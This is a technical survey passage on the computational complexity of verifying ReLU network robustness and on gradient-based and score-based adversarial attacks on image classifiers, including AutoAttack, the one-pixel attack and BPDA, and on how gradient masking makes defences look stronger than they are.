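The usual way to prove a problem NP-hard is to translate another NP-hard problem into it. A common choice is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logic formula can be true. The formula is a set of clauses joined by "and". Each clause is three literals joined by "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. Soltanalian turns such a formula into a network with one hidden layer and four ReLUs per clause.

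Take the clause "A or B or not C". The network has inputs a, b and c between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Three units respond to the three literals, and a fourth corrects for clauses with more than one true literal:

h₁ = max(0, a − ½), h₂ = max(0, b − ½), h₃ = max(0, ½ − c)

r = max(0, (a + b − c)/3)

output = ⅔(h₁ + h₂ + h₃) − r

| Inputs (a, b, c) | True literals | ⅔(h₁ + h₂ + h₃) | r | Output |
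|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The output is 1/3 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. Soltanalian proves that rounding every input to 0 or 1 never lowers the output, so inputs between 0 and 1 can't raise the maximum. At (½, ½, ½), for example, the output is −1/6.

For a formula with m clauses, the network adds up the clauses' outputs. Its maximum is (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses an assignment can leave false. This is m/3 if the formula can be satisfied and at most (m − 1)/3 if it can't. A single clause is easy to satisfy, and the difficulty comes from clauses that share variables. For example, three variables can form eight different clauses that use all three, and every assignment makes exactly one of them false, so a network for all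 eight has a maximum of 7/3 instead of 8/3.

This question is also a robustness verification problem. Let the margin be m/3 − 1/6 minus the network's output, and let the starting input have every coordinate equal to ½. The output there is −m/6, so the margin is positive. An L∞ budget of ½ allows exactly the inputs whose coordinates all lie between 0 and 1. An adversarial example exists within that budget only if the output can exceed m/3 − 1/6, which happens only if the formula can be true. A complete verifier that always finished in polynomial time would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, and P would equal NP.

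### Shallow networks, narrow networks and rough answers

The 2017 Reluplex paper proved that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard. Researchers have since looked for restrictions that make it easier, but limiting the depth does not. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proves hardness even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. The proof works for any set of allowed inputs that contains a ball, however small. A smaller perturbation budget often makes a given network easier to verify, but another network could have all its complexity inside the smaller ball.

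Limiting the width does not help either. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) shows that verification is NP-complete (NP-hard and itself in NP) for ReLU networks with only four units in each layer, if they can have any number of layers. For smooth activation functions such as tanh, it proves the same at width six, for a version of the problem that ignores borderline cases. The paper also studies networks that apply the same layers repeatedly, as a neural controller does at every time step. With no limit on the number of repetitions, no algorithm can decide in every case whether such a network ever reaches a forbidden output.

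Froese and colleagues proved that deciding whether a network ever gives a positive output is NP-hard even when the network has only one input, if the number of layers is unlimited.

An approximate distance might be enough in practice, but finding one can also be hard. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, considered algorithms that return a proven lower bound r on the distance ρ. The approximation ratio is ρ/r, so a ratio of 2 means the true distance is twice the bound. They proved that unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio of 0.99 ln n for L1 distance, where n is the number of units. For 10,000 units, 0.99 ln n is about 9, although the theorem describes how the ratio grows with n, not its value at any one size. The proof translates set cover, the problem of choosing the fewest sets from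 a list that together contain every element, into the problem of approximating this distance.

The theorem also limits attacks. Suppose a fast attack always found an adversarial example at most five times as far away as the nearest one. Dividing that example's distance by five would give a proven lower bound with a ratio of at most 5, which the theorem rules out for large networks. So if P and NP differ, no fast attack is guaranteed to come within a constant factor of the true L1 distance on every network.

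### Networks with few inputs

Listing every linear region takes about n^((ℓ−1)d) steps for a network with d inputs, ℓ layers and up to n units in each hidden layer. If d and ℓ are fixed, this is polynomial in n, but the power grows with d. An algorithm that took 2^d · n² steps would be much better, because d would no longer affect the power of n. At n = 300, the number of steps compares as follows:

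| Inputs | n^d steps | 2^d · n² steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^12 | 2.9 million |
| 10 | 5.9 × 10^24 | 92 million |

A problem is fixed-parameter tractable, or FPT, if some algorithm solves it in f(d) · N^c steps, where N is the length of the input, c is a constant and f can be any function. There was some reason to hope that exact search is FPT, because Froese, Grillo and Skutella found an FPT algorithm for deciding whether a ReLU layer is injective, meaning that it never gives two inputs the same output. The algorithm's running time is (d + 1)^d times a polynomial.

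Froese and colleagues showed that verification is probably harder. Their proof starts from the clique problem of deciding whether a group of n people contains k who all know one another. Trying every set of k people takes about n^k steps, and most researchers believe that clique is not FPT. A problem is W[1]-hard if an FPT algorithm for it would also give one for clique, and they proved that verification is W[1]-hard for networks with one hidden layer.

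They use a version of clique that divides the people into k teams and asks for one member from each. Suppose the teams are {1, 2}, {4, 8} and {13, 21}, where the numbers are people's labels. No two pairs of these labels have the same sum, so 6 can only mean 2 and 4. The translated network has one input for each team, and its output is a sum of narrow spikes of height 1:

- one spike where an input equals the label of a person on its team, and
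- one where two inputs add up to the sum for a pair of people who know each other.

If 2, 4 and 13 all know one another, the input (2, 4, 13) reaches three spikes of each kind, and the output is 6. If 4 and 13 do not know each other but the other pairs do, the output is 5. In general, the maximum is k + k(k − 1)/2 if the clique exists, and at least 1 lower if it does not. Each spike takes three ReLUs. The proof depends on using only k inputs, because an ordinary NP-hardness proof lets the number of inputs grow with the problem size.

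Verification is harder still for deeper networks. The complexity classes W[1], W[2], W[3] and so on each contain the one before. Froese and colleagues proved that verification with ℓ layers is W[ℓ−1]-hard, because additional layers can simulate alternating layers of "and" and "or" gates. So even if clique turned out to be FPT, verification of deeper networks might not be.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and its refutation

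W[1]-hardness rules out algorithms that take f(d) · N^c steps, but it would allow one that takes N^√d. With d = 100 inputs, the exponent would then be 10 instead of 100 or more. To rule out such an algorithm, Froese and colleagues relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. ETH is the hypothesis that, for some constant δ > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables.

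If ETH is true, the exponent for clique must grow in proportion to k. By the translation from clique to networks, the exponent for verification must then grow in proportion to d for any fixed number of layers, as it does when an algorithm lists the regions. Froese and colleagues therefore called such enumeration "essentially optimal", although ETH does not rule out an algorithm with a tenth of the exponent.

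In October 2026, OpenAI refuted ETH. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm as 2^O(n log log n / √log n), up to polynomial factors. This exponent grows more slowly than any constant multiple of n, which ETH had ruled out. OpenAI also published a computer-checked proof, and Anthropic released its own refutation. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had written a self-contained 18-page proof.

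The refutation affects only the results that relied on ETH:

| Result about ReLU networks | Assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|
| No polynomial-time complete verifier | P ≠ NP | stands |
| No polynomial-time approximation of the L1 distance within 0.99 ln n | P ≠ NP | stands |
| No verifier that takes f(d) · N^c steps | FPT ≠ W[1] | stands |
| For a fixed number of layers, the exponent must grow in proportion to d | ETH | lost its support |
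| Approximating the L1 distance this well takes about 2^(n^c) steps, for some c between 0 and 1 | ETH | lost its support |

The last row is a corollary that Weng and colleagues added to their theorem. The third row remains because ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1], but nobody has proved the converse. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) explains that FPT ≠ W[1] can therefore serve as a separate assumption.

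Other assumptions could restore much of what the field lost. Stefan Szeider has hypothesized that, in a graph whose vertices form a k × k grid, no algorithm can find a clique with one vertex from each row in 2^o(k log k) steps. Trying every combination would then be close to the best possible. Molter notes that this hypothesis would again make the exponent for clique grow in proportion to k. The translation into networks would then restore the claim about enumeration. A faster clique algorithm appeared in November 2026, but Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) write in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that it improves only the constant in the exponent for these grids and does not affect the hypothesis.

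Brunner and colleagues recommend the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which dates from 1990. Under SH, for every ε > 0, no algorithm can decide in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps whether a formula of length L can be true. The new algorithms don't contradict SH because they reduce the exponent by a factor smaller than any fixed power of L. Brunner and colleagues prove that most lower bounds based on ETH also hold under SH, with a slightly smaller exponent. Weng and colleagues' corollary doesn't specify c, so a version with a smaller c should hold too.

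Soltanalian's translation produces a network whose size is proportional to the formula's. Together with Brunner and colleagues' theorem, this means that if SH is true, no complete verifier can settle every network with N ReLUs in 2^(N^(1−ε)) steps, for any ε > 0. Even refuting SH might make little practical difference. For 10,000 ReLUs, reducing the exponent from N to N^0.9 would still leave 2^3981 steps.

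### Why verifiers did not become faster

Refuting ETH removes a reason to think that faster algorithms do not exist, but it does not provide such an algorithm. Fortnow points out in a post on Computational Complexity that the consequences of ETH may still be true. For example, OpenAI's algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Network verification probably has the same problem. Writing a network's arithmetic as a logic formula takes many variables for each ReLU, so a small speedup on the formula may not beat branch and bound on the network.

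The algorithm saves time on 3-SAT itself only for formulas too large for any computer to store. If we ignore the constant hidden by the O and take logarithms to base 2, the exponent n log log n / √log n equals n at 65,536 variables and falls to half of n only at 2^256 variables, or about 10^77. The actual algorithm needs even larger inputs, as Szeider calculated from its parameter settings in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. The version with the best running time tests every assignment on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. A simpler version in the main text of OpenAI's paper does the same below 2^(10^10) variables.

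Bournez and colleagues posted their results on narrow networks in November 2026, after the refutation. They prove, without assuming ETH, that the problems are complete for standard complexity classes such as NP.

### Trained networks are not worst cases

These proofs use networks built to encode formulas and graphs, not networks trained on data. NP-hardness implies only that every fast method fails on some networks, which might be very different from an image classifier. The hard cases may depend on exact relationships between weights that would not occur in a trained network.

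Soltanalian tested this idea by adding random noise to every weight and constant. The original weights lie between −1 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2^−11, or about 0.0005. Even with this noise, no complete verifier can have a polynomial expected running time on the noisy versions of every network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems in polynomial time.

The main difficulty in the proof is keeping the noise from changing the answer. If a formula is only one clause short of being true, the network's maximum output is just 1/3 too low, and small changes to thousands of weights could hide the difference. Soltanalian therefore starts from formulas that either can be true or have at least a tenth of their clauses false under every assignment, and telling these two kinds apart is also NP-hard. Their maximum outputs differ by at least m/30, where m is the number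 of clauses, so the gap grows with m, as does the combined effect of the noise. At this noise level, the probability that the answer changes is at most e^(−m/8), or 0.03% for 64 clauses.

The theorem shows that the hard cases don't rely on exact alignment, but we can infer little from it about trained networks, because the noise is very small and the networks it is added to still encode the hardest formulas. Soltanalian says that the result does not predict how long a verifier takes on networks trained on particular data. It also doesn't rule out fast algorithms that exploit special structure, such as large margins produced by training or a small number of ReLUs that can change state.

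The number of undecided ReLUs helps explain why verifiers often succeed. A network may have thousands of units, but if only 20 can change state within the budget, a verifier has at most 2^20 (about a million) combinations to check. Training can reduce the number of undecided units or tighten a verifier's bounds. For example, the verifier that Salman and colleagues used finished every image only on the network trained for provable robustness.

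Results on real networks are also much better than the worst-case theorems suggest. After proving inapproximability, Weng and colleagues introduced a fast method for computing lower bounds, which confines each undecided ReLU between two parallel lines. On small networks, the exact distances from Reluplex were only two to three times these bounds, and the new method was more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex. It also handled networks with more than 10,000 units in tens of seconds on one processor core. The comparison with exact distances covers only cases that Reluplex could finish, which were probably easier than average. For larger networks, Weng and colleagues could compare their bounds only with those from slower methods, which were usually within about 10% of theirs.

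Typical networks aren't always easy to verify either. Even the winner of the 2026 verification competition left more than a third of the problems on small vision transformers unsolved. A better verifier might solve them, so those failures don't show that the problems are inherently hard. No theorem yet identifies which trained networks a verifier can check quickly, so the only way to find out is to run a verifier on them.

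## Searches guided by gradients or scores

A CIFAR-10 image has about 10^3780 candidates within 8 levels of it, yet the most widely used attacks make fewer than 10,000 queries per image. Each query in an exhaustive search gives the label of one candidate and no information about the rest. An attack with access to gradients gets 3,072 slopes from a single backward pass, which it uses to predict how any small combination of pixel changes will affect the scores. The attack tests only the candidates that look promising, so it can miss adversarial examples where the prediction is wrong.

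### The penalty method and the one-step attack

To find the nearest image with some chosen label l, one would minimise the size of a change r on the condition that the network labels x + r as l. A label offers no slope to follow, because it stays constant until it jumps. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition with a penalty and minimised

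c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

while keeping every pixel in its legal range. A large c keeps the image close to the original but may leave its label unchanged, so the attack runs L-BFGS for several values of c. L-BFGS estimates the function's curvature from recent gradients and uses it to choose each step. This would find the nearest image if the loss were convex. A network's loss generally isn't, and L-BFGS can settle in a local minimum, where no small change helps although a better solution exists elsewhere.

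Running a full optimisation for every c also made the method too expensive for producing training examples, as Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out. Their one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), is

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇loss(x))

FGSM is meant to increase the loss for the correct label. As with the linear classifier, its perturbation would be the worst change within the L∞ budget if the loss were linear. FGSM needs only two queries, one forward and one backward, but it tests only one of the ball's 2^3072 corners.

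The slopes can change before the step ends. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its FGSM version lie in different linear regions, and that the line between them crosses more regions than a line in a random direction. The paper concludes that this refutes the linear explanation of adversarial examples, which may be too strong, since a line could cross many regions while the network's slopes barely change. But the finding gives an attacker reason to recompute the gradient along the way.

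### Two steps of projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size η:

x ← P(x + η·sign(∇loss(x)))

The projection P moves the point to the nearest allowed point. For an L∞ budget, it clips each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the legal range. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) used 20 steps of 0.15ε for most of its attacks of this type, which required about 40 queries. Seven steps of this size are enough to get from the centre of the ε-ball to its edge.

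The small network from the branch-and-bound example shows how this works. It has inputs x and y, units a = max(0, x + y), b = max(0, x − y) and c = max(0, y), and the margin 1.5 − a − b + c. The original input is (0, 0) and the budget is 1. At that point every unit sits exactly at its bend, where standard software sets the slope to zero, so an attack that began there would never move. PGD usually starts from a random point in the ball instead. Let this be (0.2, 0.1), with η = 0.5. We want to lower the margin, so each coordinate moves against the sign of its slope:

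| Step | Point | Margin | Gradient of margin | After the move | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.2, 0.1) | 1.2 | (−2, 1) | (0.7, −0.4) | (0.7, −0.4) |
| 2 | (0.7, −0.4) | 0.1 | (−2, 0) | (1.2, −0.4) | (1, −0.4) |

The first step takes y below zero and switches off c, so the gradient with respect to y is zero in the second step and y doesn't change. The second step takes x past the budget, and the projection brings it back to 1. The margin at (1, −0.4) is −0.5, so this point is an adversarial example.

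### Which loss to follow

The usual loss for training classifiers is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Its gradient shrinks as the network becomes more confident. If the correct class's score is 110 higher than every other score, the other classes have probabilities of around 10^−48, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient is then exactly zero, so PGD has no direction in which to move, even if an adversarial example is close by.

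In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner returned to the penalty method and developed attacks for L0, L2 and L∞. The loss now named after them uses the scores directly:

CW = (highest score of a wrong class) − (score of the correct class)

This is the smallest margin with its sign reversed. It becomes positive exactly when the label is wrong, and its gradient does not shrink as the network becomes more confident.

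The size of the CW loss still depends on the scale of the scores, which doesn't affect any label. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) removes this dependence by dividing the loss by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. The result is the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where "logits" is another word for scores. With scores of 10, 4 and 1 and the first class correct, DLR is −6/9, and it stays −6/9 if every score is a thousand times larger. In tests on 43 networks, the robust accuracy measured with CW was up to 21 percentage points higher than with DLR, and never more than 5 points lower.

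### Minimum-norm attacks

PGD looks for any adversarial example within the budget. In the worked example, it returned one at distance 1, but the nearest ones lie just beyond 0.75. A minimum-norm attack tries to find that smaller distance in a single run, without a binary search over budgets.

One way is to apply the formula for linear classifiers at the current point. At (1, −0.4), the margin is −0.5 and the L1 norm of its gradient is 2, so the boundary should be 0.5/2 = 0.25 away. Moving x back by 0.25 gives (0.75, −0.4), which is on the boundary, and no boundary point is closer to (0, 0). The estimate is exact here because the path stays inside one linear region. In a larger network, the attack has to repeat the calculation.

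The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), works this way. It projects onto the estimated boundary and the legal pixel range together, which avoids impossible answers such as the pixel value of 4/3 in the linear example at the start. Other minimum-norm attacks adjust the budget during the search. Scionis and colleagues adapted PGD so that the ball shrinks after each success and grows after each failure.

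None of these attacks can tell whether a closer example lies beyond another part of the boundary.

### AutoAttack

Each of these methods has settings, and a poor choice can make a network look robust. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to run without any tuning. It applies four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail:

1. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss chooses its own step size. It starts at 2ε, wide enough to cross the ball, and checks its progress after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 of its 100 steps. If fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far.
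2. Auto-PGD with a targeted form of DLR runs once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. It works when cross-entropy gradients vanish, and aiming at each class separately leads it to parts of the ball that an untargeted run may never visit.
3. FAB, also aimed at nine classes, follows the decision boundary instead of raising a loss within a fixed ball.
4. Square Attack uses up to 5,000 forward passes and no gradients, so it still works where gradients are useless.

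Results for three networks show how much the components differ. The first two used PGD examples in training, and the third a variant called sensible adversarial learning. The figures are robust accuracies in per cent, so lower means a stronger attack:

| Network and L∞ budget | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD training, 8/255 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
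| MNIST, PGD training, 0.3 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |
| CIFAR-10, sensible training, 8/255 | 56.64 | 35.93 | 35.41 | 61.30 | 34.22 |

Square Attack was the weakest on both CIFAR-10 networks and the strongest on MNIST. Over 49 networks, the DLR version was the most dependable, never more than 12 points worse than the best single attack, whereas the cross-entropy version was up to 89 points worse. The four attacks together gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for all but one network.

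The number of queries AutoAttack makes depends on the network, because its later attacks run only on images that withstood the earlier ones. In Scionis and colleagues' 2026 comparison of 30 networks, the average ranged from 183 to 7,566 queries per image. The highest average came from a CIFAR-10 network with a robust accuracy of 77.1% at an L2 budget of 0.5. Under L∞, the highest was 6,691. These averages imply between 9,000 and 10,000 queries for an image that withstands all four attacks.

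Scionis and colleagues also built sets of minimum-norm attacks with a fixed limit of 12,000 queries. At the standard perturbation budgets, these sets found a robust accuracy at least as low as AutoAttack's on 29 of the 30 networks under L2, 20 under L1 and 13 under L∞. They also give the whole robustness–perturbation curve, while AutoAttack has to run again for each perturbation budget. But they all rely on gradients, so they can't replace Square Attack on a network whose gradients are misleading.

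### Searching with scores alone

Without gradients, an attack can still compare the scores of the images it tries. The one-pixel attack of Su and colleagues does this with differential evolution. It keeps a population of 400 candidates, each with five numbers: the row and column of one pixel, and its new red, green and blue values. To create a new candidate, it picks three existing ones at random and computes

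first + 0.5 × (second − third)

for each number. If their columns are 10, 20 and 14, the new column is 13. The new candidate replaces an old one if it gets closer to fooling the network. As the population gathers around promising pixels, the differences shrink and so do the steps. The search stops after at most 100 generations, or about 40,000 queries. On CIFAR-10 it needed 12,400 to 20,000 on average, depending on the network.

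Su and colleagues tested it on two versions of the CIFAR-10 test images, one from the competition site Kaggle and one from the original collection. On the Kaggle images, they compared it with changing random pixels to random colours:

| Network | Success, Kaggle images | Random changes, Kaggle images | Success, original images |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional | 68.7% | 49.7% | 22.6% |
| Network-in-network | 72.9% | 41.7% | 35.2% |
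| VGG16 | 63.5% | 15.6% | 31.4% |

The Kaggle collection includes rotated, clipped and blurred images, and images with bad pixels. Su and colleagues think the attacks succeeded less often on the original images because the networks classified these more accurately and confidently. The Kaggle test also included images that the networks already misclassified, which the original test left out. These made up only 12% to 15% of the Kaggle images, so they can't account for most of the gap. Su and colleagues also altered two of the networks slightly and used a smaller population for the targeted attacks on original images. No experiment separates these causes, but the lower rates on the original images are a better estimate of how often changing one pixel can fool a network on a clean image.

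Differential evolution uses about a millionth of the queries that an exhaustive one-pixel search needs, but it can't prove that an image is robust when it fails to change the classification. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that differential evolution still dominates research on one-pixel attacks, though methods that need fewer queries are becoming more common.

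Square Attack changes many pixels at once. It picks a square patch at random, shifts its colours up or down by the full budget, and keeps the change if the margin falls. The patches get smaller as the search goes on. The attack never tries most combinations of pixel changes, and it discards any patch that would help only together with a later one.

GreedyPixel, by Wang and colleagues, replaces the random choices with a fixed procedure. Instead of trying every corner of the ball, it visits one pixel at a time and leaves the others as they are. A pixel with C colour channels has 2^C combinations of +ε and −ε, and the attack keeps the best one if it lowers the margin. A pass over an image of height H and width W therefore costs

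H × W × 2^C

queries. For CIFAR-10 this is 32 × 32 × 8 = 8,192. To reach the most influential pixels first, GreedyPixel ranks them by their gradients in a second network that the attacker does have access to.

At a perturbation budget of 4/255, the attack fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on all 1,000 test images, using 1,997 queries on average. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, it succeeded on 60% of images with a limit of 20,000 queries, which is too few for one full pass. With the target network's gradients and no query limit, it succeeded on every ImageNet image, as did AutoAttack.

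Wang and colleagues state that after one pass, no single-pixel change can lower the loss further. This holds only after a pass that changes nothing, because changing one pixel can make a different choice better for an earlier pixel. Even then, the result is only a local minimum. They also describe it as often close to the best corner, but nobody can check this by enumerating all 10^925 corners.

### Why local search often works, and where it stalls

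A non-convex loss can have many local maxima, and a gradient attack reaches only one per run. This matters less if most are about equally high. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), the paper that made PGD the standard attack, examined this on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. PGD runs started from different random points ended far apart in the ball but at similar losses, with no extreme outliers in 100,000 restarts. If nearly all the maxima are high enough to change the label, an attack can succeed by reaching any of them. The similar losses also fit the results from Reluplex, where a gradient attack usually came close to the proven minimum distance.

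Failed restarts are weak evidence that no hard-to-reach peak exists. In the one-input network, with a budget of 0.3 around x = 0.9, a search in small steps fails if it starts to the left of x = 1 and succeeds if it starts to the right. A third of the range is on the right, so the probability that five random starts all fail is (2/3)^5, or 13%, and for ten starts it is 1.7%. But suppose an adversarial example is reachable only if 20 coordinates each start in the right third of their range. The chance of this is about 3 in 10 billion per restart, so a few more restarts would make no practical difference.

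Searches also stall where the margin is flat. In the earlier example with the margin 1 − 2·max(0, u + v − 1), the label changes only if u and v rise together. The gradient is zero at the starting point, so PGD doesn't move unless it starts elsewhere. If u and v were two pixels, changing either one alone wouldn't improve the score, so GreedyPixel would leave both unchanged. An exhaustive search of the four corners would find the adversarial example.

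### Current robust accuracy

In April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench at an L∞ budget of 8/255 was a WideResNet-94-16, a large convolutional network trained with 300 million synthetic images. It classified 93.68% of ordinary test images correctly and had a robust accuracy of 73.71%. The network from the 2017 PGD paper has a robust accuracy of 44.04% on the same test. For CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, the leader was a WideResNet-70-16 with a robust accuracy of 42.66%.

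RobustBench ranks networks by the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has produced. Another CIFAR-10 network would lead with 75.28% if only AutoAttack counted, but attacks adapted to its design reduced its accuracy to 73.10%. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reports 76.63% at the same budget for a network that starts each run from a random internal state. This figure isn't directly comparable with the leaderboard's because it comes from a version of AutoAttack that averages over 20 runs to account for the randomness.

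One much weaker CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard is provably robust on at least 32.24% of its test images. AutoAttack measured 32.64%, so the search overstated robust accuracy by at most 0.4 points. The network's designers trained it to be easy to verify, which may also have made its robustness easier to estimate accurately with attacks. The leaderboard gives no proven lower bound for the network in first place, whose true robust accuracy could be well below 73.71%.

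## How to tell a weak search from a robust network

When an attack finds no adversarial example, the network may be robust or the attack may have searched badly. A common cause of bad searches is gradient masking, where a network still has adversarial examples but its gradients are useless for finding them.

### A rounding step that hides the boundary

Suppose a classifier has one input x between 0 and 1 and computes the score x − 0.55. It assigns one class when the score is positive and the other when it is negative. At x = 0.72 the score has slope 1, so an attack with a budget of 0.2 can follow the slope down to x = 0.52, past the boundary at 0.55.

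Now suppose a defender rounds the input to the nearest tenth before passing it to the classifier. Inputs just above 0.55 become 0.6 and inputs just below it become 0.5, so the label still changes at 0.55, and the distance from 0.72 is still 0.17. But the score is now a step function. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined, so PGD never moves from 0.72.

An attacker can get around this by running the classifier with the rounding step but computing the gradient as if rounding had a slope of 1. With steps of 0.05, the attack goes as follows:

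| Step | Input | After rounding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | 0.7 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.7 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.5 | −0.05 |

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced this method as Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). It keeps the troublesome step in the forward pass, but computes gradients as if that step were a smooth function with similar outputs. If the attacker also uses the smooth function in the forward pass, the attack works much less well or fails completely, probably because it is then searching a different network.

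Randomness can also mask gradients. If a defence adds random noise or transforms each image at random, a single gradient reflects one random draw and may point the wrong way for the next. Attackers therefore average the gradient over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). Other defences run an image through a long optimisation loop before classifying it, and the gradient vanishes or explodes as it passes back through the loop. Athalye and colleagues avoid the loop by searching only among images that it would leave unchanged.

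Gradient masking can also arise by accident, for example when a network is so confident that its cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. According to the review *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), research from 2025 found masking in TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, at some settings of the batch size, learning rate and weight on robustness.

### Published defences that failed new tests

Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed, without proof, to be robust against an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on masked gradients. Under attacks designed to get past the masking, accuracy fell to 0% for four of the seven and to 5% and 9% for two others. Some of the papers had combined their defence with adversarial training, but these figures are for the defence alone. The seventh kept 55%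 accuracy on MNIST. In theory an attack could have reduced this to zero, but imperfections in the defence's own components made that attack fail in practice.

The two defences without masking both used adversarial training. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network kept 47% accuracy at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), though AutoAttack later lowered this to 44%. The other kept 15% accuracy at half that budget.

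An adaptive attack is tailored to the defence under test. For example, it might use a smooth replacement for the defence's rounding step. *On Adaptive Attacks* (2020) reports that almost no papers on defences included such attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. The paper then examined thirteen recent defences from major conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, so the attacks that designers had tried on their own defences were still too weak.

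Croce and Hein showed the same year that many evaluations had missed adversarial examples that a standard attack could find. According to Talluri, they tested more than 50 models with AutoAttack, and robust accuracy was often more than 10 percentage points lower than the published figure.

AutoAttack can also miss adversarial examples. Talluri cites a later attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Purification, which uses an image-generating model to remove perturbations before classification, also appeared robust, but its measured robustness fell sharply once researchers computed the gradients through the generating process correctly and sampled its randomness properly.

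*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Researchers choose which defences to re-test, so we can't infer from this count what share of all defences would fail.

### Checks on a failed attack

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of gradient masking, each of which is a result that a working attack should not produce.

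More steps should not make an attack less successful. If FGSM's single step fools a network on more images than PGD does, PGD has probably become stuck.

Two signs of a weak search are a success rate that doesn't rise with the budget and an accuracy that stays well above random guessing when the budget is very large. On the 0–1 scale, an L∞ budget of 0.5 is enough to bring accuracy down to chance, because the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The network gives this grey image a single label, which is correct for only 10% of the CIFAR-10 test images. With no limit, accuracy should reach zero, since the attacker can swap the image for a picture of something else. PGD fails this check on the rounding classifier, where accuracy stays at 0.72 however large the budget is.

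A search that uses gradients should do at least as well as one that doesn't, because an attacker who has the gradients can always ignore them. If using them gives worse results, they must be misleading the search. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, beat the gradient attacks on the PGD-trained MNIST network, which suggests that the network's gradients were partly masked.

Random sampling is a simpler version of this test. Athalye and colleagues say that even 100,000 random points should not turn up an adversarial example where a gradient attack has failed. In the rounding example, PGD from x = 0.72 finds no adversarial example, but 7.5% of the inputs within 0.2 of that point have the other label, so a hundred random inputs from that range would almost certainly include one.

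These checks can reveal a weak attack, but passing them doesn't prove that an attack is strong. Athalye and colleagues warned that the five signs might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence did not mask gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found that parametric noise injection masks gradients, although its designers had reported none of the five signs. This defence adds random noise inside a network and learns during training how much to add.

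Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without the noise, all on adversarial examples, and attacked them with 10 steps of PGD. They then repeated the attack on the noisy networks with each gradient averaged over 25 random draws. These are the robust accuracies on 100 ImageNet classes at a budget of 4/255:

| Network | Ordinary PGD | PGD with averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 50.9% | not needed |
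| One noise level per layer | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| One noise level per weight | 63.4% | 48.0% |

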